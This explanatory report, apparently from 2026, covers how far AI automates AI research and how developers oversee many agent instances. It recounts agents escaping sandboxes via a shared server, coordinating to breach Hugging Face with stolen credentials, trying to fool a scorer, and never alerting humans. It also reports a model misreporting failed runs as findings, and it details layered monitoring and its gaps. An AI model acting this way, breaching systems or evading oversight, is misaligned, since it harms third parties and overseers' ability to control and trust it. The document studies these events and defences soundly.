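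The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about the difficult parts. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models have recently become so good at, because researchers can check the answers and AI can practise on the problems thousands of times. He estimates that an AI researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. But testing a promising training method may require a large training run, whereas software can check a finished proof with little compute. Researchers who did 50 times as much work would also need more of these runs.

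### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the feedback without first settling the elasticity. They multiply three numbers:

1. the percentage by which the efficiency of AI software eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%;
2. the increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
3. the increase in capability from more efficient software.

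If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people.

They use 1 for the first number because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index score. To keep progress from slowing as ideas become harder to find, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

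The actual increase appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude Mythos Preview, which comes to 9% per point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be strengthening.

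The margin between the two percentages is less certain than it looks. Ho's newer estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

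The fourfold gain is doubtful too. It comes from the staff's own reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% per point over 16 points.

In September 2026, Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* estimated a larger gap, with the feedback needing to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a range close to Naam's, about 3.5 to 7 times, if the survey's gains replace the fourfold gain it used. Much of the difference between the two results may therefore come from how much one trusts what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity.

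Naam also argues that AI still handles only short pieces of research. OpenAI's models achieved an 80% success rate without help only on internal research tasks that would have taken a person about 15 minutes. He compares this with a four-hour result on benchmarks, but admits that the tasks differ. A fully automated research project needs long chains of such steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time and nobody corrected the errors, ten steps in a row would succeed about 11% of the time.

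The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress now takes more research spending, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

Naam's case also rested on the absence of any acceleration in AI progress, which newer evidence calls into question. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle from algorithms, compute or data in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted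 most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because AI can make research twice as fast without speeding it up any further.

Forecasts also differ in what they predict. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress measured in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation rather than the speed of progress, so both he and the sceptical forecasters could be right.

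### Fields with cheap tests and fields with slow ones

The same production function applies outside AI research if *K* stands for whatever the field needs to test its ideas. Mathematics and much software work need very little, because automatic tests and proof checkers such as Lean make results easy to check. Adding AI researchers in these fields could therefore keep raising output for longer, although they still need chips to run on and may run out of ideas that current models can find.

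AI is also easier to train in these fields. A model can generate many mathematical problems and solutions and keep the ones that pass a check, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. Good training data is harder to produce where checking an answer takes expert judgement or contact with the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could accelerate in coding and mathematics well before it does in work that is harder to check. AI research could speed up in this way while most of the economy changed much more slowly.

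In biomedicine and robotics, physical experiments are likely to limit the speed of research. AI researchers can propose a hundred times as many treatments, but laboratories have to test them and patients take time to respond. If the elasticity is 0.5 and laboratory capacity stays fixed, unlimited AI researchers can at most double output, just as with chips. Accurate simulations could replace some of the trials, but only after someone has checked them against real results.

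Inference Magazine expects experiments to limit chip research too. This matters for AI research because better chips would relieve its shortage of compute for experiments. An AI workforce might design such chips quickly, but manufacturers would still have to make and test them before anyone could use them.

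## What developers have measured of AI's part in their own research

Whether AI speeds up AI research depends partly on how much of that research it already does, and outsiders can see little of this. Public tests measure what models can do. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that such tests can't show how much faster a company develops AI by using its own models. Only the developers have the records needed to measure that. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the evidence "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

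| Measure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Ratings by Claude |
| Agents running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform | About 30,000, August 2026 | Count |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Count |
| Speedup of Anthropic's research from AI | Less than twofold, August 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |
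| Agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Count |
| Share of OpenAI agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human help | Over half, during 2026 | Ratings by an AI classifier |
| Models that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | None of six, November 2026 | Tests on Epoch AI's own work |

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that gives each kind of research work a level from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More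 than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used its own judgement to rate how far current AI automates over sixty research tasks. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff had done these tasks, and separate instances of Claude then assigned the levels. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic wants other laboratories to be able to repeat the method, with outsiders checking the results.

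Such checks are needed because AI models can overrate AI work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the Center for AI Safety compared AI judges with human ones on freelance projects, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. If Claude overrated its own role by the same factor as the judges overrated Opus 4.8, it would lead about 10% of Anthropic's research work, not 26%. The comparison is loose. The AI judges of freelance work went wrong largely because they couldn't operate the professional software needed to inspect the files, whereas Anthropic's graders read work records. The AI judges also ranked the models in the right order, so the rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% figure.

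A task counts only once it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4, so the share can jump when many tasks are just below that line. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If the autonomy of tasks follows a normal distribution, the rise takes an average shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, which is a big change for six months.

### Thirty thousand agents and most of the code

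Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary gives the number as "over 30,000" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If all 30,000 ran around the clock, they worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents that month. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision roughly every 80 seconds on average, day and night. A decision counts the same whether the agent is designing an experiment or checking every minute whether a training run has crashed.

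Running the 30,000 agents probably took a small part of Anthropic's chips. Li and Bye's forecast implies that one GB300 can run one to five agents using a top model. At that rate, 30,000 agents need 6,000 to 30,000 chips, or 15,000 to 76,000 H100e. That is 1% to 6% of the compute Anthropic had in December 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by August. The conversion is rough because Anthropic uses many other kinds of chip, but it could probably have run several times as many agents if its researchers had had good uses for them.

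Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which was more than 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share is simple to count but is a poor measure of speed. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, Claude's share would be 80% and the company would have five times as much new code. The share would also be 80% if the total stayed the same and the engineers wrote only a fifth as much, leaving them time for other work. In either case, the share doesn't show how much the extra code or time improved the next model.

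### Whether Anthropic's research goes twice as fast

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Of all Anthropic's measures, this direct judgment of the speedup is the most relevant to the pace of AI, but it is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

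An earlier edition, the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, relied partly on a survey of staff. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In METR's own research, people answering similar surveys had been poorly calibrated. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms don't show that the August judgement is wrong, but they are a reason not to trust staff impressions very far in either direction.

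METR estimated in November that the pace of research had doubled, mostly because of AI. This may be compatible with what Anthropic wrote in August, since METR compared the present pace with the pace before October 2025, while Anthropic compared it with an imagined present without AI. If something other than AI caused a quarter of the doubling, on a logarithmic scale, AI's part would be a factor of about 1.7. AI already helped somewhat before October 2025, so the factor would be higher in a comparison with no AI at all. Research may also have sped up between August and November.

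### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal itself and used its own measurements to judge that it had succeeded. The definition sets no minimum success rate for the system.

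OpenAI has some evidence on shorter tasks. It had an AI classifier examine its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. For example, if agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks, they succeeded without help at fewer than 35%.

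An intervention could be a trivial reminder or the idea that solved the problem, and both count equally in the figure. The figure also covers about six months in which the models improved, so the newest agents may need less help. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may well include the more open-ended research. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and they chose harder ones as the agents improved, which lowers the measured success rate even though the agents have become more useful.

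The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday covers the whole research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, roughly the cost of a day's work by an engineer at $50 to $100 an hour, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A fairly small group could therefore account for most of the agents' hours.

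OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list. In January, most went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share. Tokens are a poor measure of planning because a decision about what to research next may take only a few hundred words but determine how a team spends its month.

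Some of the most convincing evidence comes from requests for help at OpenAI. Researchers there used to ask colleagues for help in an internal channel when their experiments wouldn't run, and some teams held office hours for them. Posts in the channel have declined, fewer people come to office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI judge, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents appear to have removed a real but minor obstacle. Researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI has much more compute now, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

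### How agents do on other people's research

Researchers outside the companies have checked the agents' work more strictly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that agents can complete every practical step of a project and still produce research that an expert won't accept.

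Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. In the first round, in October, it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

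In one failure directly relevant to AI research, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the conclusions would have been misled, and finding the mistake required checking how Astra had set up the experiment. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

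*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for an employee in the November round either, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. The test somewhat understates progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. For example, it dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 usually got them right at the first attempt, and it now partly automates making such charts in its daily work.

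These results are consistent with Anthropic's 26%. Under Anthropic's definition, Claude can lead a task while a person supervises and corrects it. Epoch AI tests whether it could use a model's result without corrections. A model could therefore lead a large share of Epoch AI's work by Anthropic's definition and still fail every task in the test.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have beaten experienced researchers in at least one study, on a problem where solutions could be scored. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude develop training methods to correct alignment failures, where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers under the same rules closed 20%.

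Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this study, and the human average comes from only six people. The comparison also includes the benchmarks that the methods were trained against, so part of Claude's lead could come from fitting those benchmarks. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. A problem with a clear score suits agents because they can keep testing variations and see which ones help, whereas the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge whether the research was good.

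Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix such failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to learn whether a model could one day align its own successors. In a sample week in July, safety work took 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research, compared with 6% of its compute for all AI R&D. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

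### How 30,000 agents can leave the pace below double

Amdahl's law partly explains why agents working the hours of 126,000 people haven't doubled the speed of research at one company. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this problem, since people there now have to review more code than they can easily keep up with.

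People also can't direct so many agents closely. If each researcher ran four at once, which OpenAI counts as highly concurrent use, 30,000 agents would need 7,500 researchers at every hour of the day. Epoch AI estimated that all frontier developers together had about 10,000 staff in 2025. Most of Anthropic's agents must therefore be helpers started by other agents, or work for long stretches with nobody watching. They can do plenty of troubleshooting and monitoring this way, but that may add little to the next model.

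Experiments also need chips, whether a person or an AI proposes them. OpenAI restricted work with Astra on 7 August, after finding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that OpenAI had more ideas than chips to test them on, although researchers might not otherwise have bothered with some of the replacement experiments.

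A shortage of chips could limit the pace of research even if every agent were as good as a human researcher. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and its agents added the equivalent of another 126,000, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast in Whitfill and Wu's model with equal shares, an elasticity of 0.5 and a parallelisation exponent of 0.6. With an elasticity of 1, it would be more than four times as fast. A speedup of less than two would therefore be expected either if the agents were excellent but short of chips or if they had enough chips but did mostly minor work. Anthropic's published figures aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

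Finally, the agents are new. Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research in March, so the models Anthropic released by August came mostly from research that people led. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers until June. If the delay between research and release is the main reason for the modest speedup, progress should accelerate during 2027 even if the companies add no more agents.

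## How large groups of instances have acted outside their instructions

Agents that work for long periods without supervision may do things nobody asked for, and they may do them together if they can exchange messages. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report on the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside investigation the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

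### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

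Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal server. Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible used this server to leave a request for help where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

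OpenAI had received several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the server since May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, agents used the server so heavily that it failed. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The company rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The rebuild erased the agents' old message board, but the people in charge of incident response had not understood that agents were communicating, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

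### The attack and how it ended

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon another agent became the first to run its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also copied four private code repositories.

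OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, the third day of the attack. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

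OpenAI noticed this only on 19 July, when a security alert led its staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also restricted its research systems' network access and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and tests.

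### What the number of agents added

Running many agents makes rare discoveries likely, just as repeated attempts at a problem do. If the agents were really isolated, a discovery would help only the agent that made it, but on a shared board hundreds can use it the same day.

The group's work also continued when individual agents failed or ran out of budget. Ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down every agent in the first group would not alone have prevented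 this, because the material would still have been on the server.

Agents in a group could also run risky experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone, because the experiment might end the agent's run before it could use the result. An agent with little budget left could volunteer and leave the result for others, and some did so under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. When one volunteer never reported back, the others warned everybody not to repeat its experiment.

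Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time. They also warn that the AI agents they used to analyse the records may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The group often coordinated badly. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. The group also depended on its coordinators, and activity fell sharply after they stopped, although the attack had also produced little that helped it pass the test.

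Agents copied each other's working habits. Two separately invented personal mailboxes, which others then adopted. Some began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name.

The agents also copied a mistaken belief. Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed without accessing Hugging Face. They had trouble finding this out because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a scorer that apparently didn't exist, and adding more agents with the same belief did not correct the mistake.

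### Who joined and who held back

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that the first breach had worked. Most didn't need orders to join. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 97 wanted information about the scorer. The plan seems to have spread through the board among agents that already had the same goal. Being on the board may also have weakened their restraint. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

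About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, probably because most of them were not active on the board while it was growing. Of the 533 that were, fewer than 54 stayed out, so few agents can have refused. The investigators describe one agent that called the activity malicious and avoided it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen credentials. Agents could also restrain one another, as well as encourage one another. A third agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

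No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### METR's reading of the motive, and its limits

In METR's analysis, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In the sample of 100, about 60 agents had this as their main motive, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's explanation accounts better for why so many agents cooperated, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them, while the answer to one task helps only the agents working on it.

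In the transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, which agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious ones, but could have missed others that were more carefully made.

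OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not include how its training had led to this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

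The agents left an unusually clear record because they wrote down their plans and rarely tried to hide them from people. A group that concealed its reasoning would be much harder to investigate. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last such warning.

### A flaw in the model, its training or the test

One possible explanation is that every copy of the model had the same flaw. In training, the research model had sometimes received a reward after copying a hidden answer or breaking into part of its environment, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on. Agents had also misbehaved individually before the July board existed. On 13 May, one used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file missing from its task.

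But a shared flaw is probably not the whole explanation, because hundreds of agents changed course within hours of one agent's success and took on different roles. If the flaw alone were responsible, each agent should have attacked at its own pace. A shared flaw does more to explain why so few refused.

Training agents to cooperate may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers and gave up their own runs for others. OpenAI believes its models got into the habit of messaging each other through its official tool, then did the same through improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, increased sharply. A fair test of this explanation would compare the model with a version trained the same way but without the cooperation training.

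The strongest evidence is that tasks no model has ever solved made up 22% of the test (198 of 898 tasks) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may be because an agent stuck on a hard task has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that agents could become over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

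Similar behaviour occurred on a different kind of task, so a faulty test can't be the only cause. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look up information on the web without writing anything there, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

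The causes are also hard to separate because they influenced each other. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the earlier message board, so the model may have learned a habit from a fault in its training environment. The record supports a combination of causes: impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way to cheat, training had made them persistent and ready to cooperate, and the board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. To find out how much each cause contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the test and change one of them at a time.

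### Other incidents

The wiki activity took place mainly in May and June, but outsiders discovered it only in August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that investigators then found 18 to 23 more sites that agents had used in the same way. OpenAI said that this was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both the wiki report and *AI 2027*, says that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately and that *AI 2027* "undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early".

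Agents also used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access, according to *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates this activity to March 2026 or earlier and links some of it to the groups attributed to OpenAI. The agents tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two more failed attempts and finds no case in which agents reached non-public information. Agents gained much less from working in groups in these incidents than they did at Hugging Face.

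In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported three events from October, during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not access private data. A single agent could do either of these things, so the events suggest that keeping agents apart would prevent only some of this behaviour. They are not evidence that the size of the group mattered.

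## How people, software and rules can oversee so many instances

If 300,000 instances each write 20 tokens a second, they produce about 520 billion tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read about 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take more than 3.2 million people. Reading just 0.1% would take over 3,000 people, about a third of the total staff that Epoch AI estimated for the frontier developers in 2025.

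Supervisors could read reports instead of transcripts. If each instance wrote one 500-token report a day, it would take fewer than 1,000 people to read them all. But a report leaves out whatever the instance overlooked or misunderstood, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's account of its failed runs for Epoch AI.

People could also read a random sample of complete transcripts, which works well for finding common faults but can't be relied on to catch a rare one, such as a single agent deleting a database. If they read one session in a thousand, a fault that occurs in 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, while a fault that occurs in only one session has a 0.1% chance.

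### Human review when output doubles

Software companies already have a small version of this problem, because AI lets their developers write code faster than colleagues can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it becomes part of the product.

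The company reached the goal in the tenth month. In April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

People reviewed a smaller share of the work, and less closely. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Because the total number of pull requests grew, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

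Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no rise in follow-up repairs after AI-written changes. These measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so they rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The company was also unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In the main estimate, AI use accounts for only about a 1.5-fold rise in each developer's output, because other changes at the company also contributed.

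Even so, doubling output was enough to move much of the checking from people to software. A developer running hundreds of thousands of agents would have to move nearly all of it.

### What an automated monitor reads and costs

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that follows what an agent does and flags anything suspicious. It can read the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. Some monitors also use *activations*, the numbers that the agent's model calculates internally for each token. A small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany unwanted behaviour. A probe needs little extra computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

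A monitor that checks each action separately can miss problems that arise only from their combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to open a customer's file and send emails, but not to email the file to a stranger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) therefore recommends judging the whole sequence of actions, especially when an agent works for days. The company had paused internal use of one long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. When OpenAI replayed some of those situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

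OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system the company has since built, in which each layer uses more compute on fewer cases than the one before. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes in the first layer are set to catch as much as possible, even if this causes some false alarms. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. There, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in the third layer goes through the original agent's earlier contexts and can run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

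The AI reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions directly, without using the probes first. It does so at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up context. Because one turn can take hours, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored, though this varies substantially between jobs. At that rate, monitoring 300,000 instances takes as much compute as running another 60,000. A developer with enough chips for 300,000 unmonitored instances could run 250,000 monitored ones. That is a large reduction, but monitoring this way is far more feasible than hiring millions of people to read the instances' work. A monitor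 can use less compute than the agent it checks partly because it mostly reads, which takes chips less time than writing.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Serious violations may be very rare in any one session, but a large workforce completes a great many sessions. If each session lasts six hours, 300,000 instances complete 1.2 million a day. Let *b* be the share of sessions with a serious violation, *t* the share of violations that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

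*b · t / (b · t + (1 − b) · f)*

The table assumes that one session in 100,000 contains a serious violation, or 12 a day, and that the monitor catches 95% of them. It also assumes that a person takes half an hour to check an alarm and works eight hours a day.

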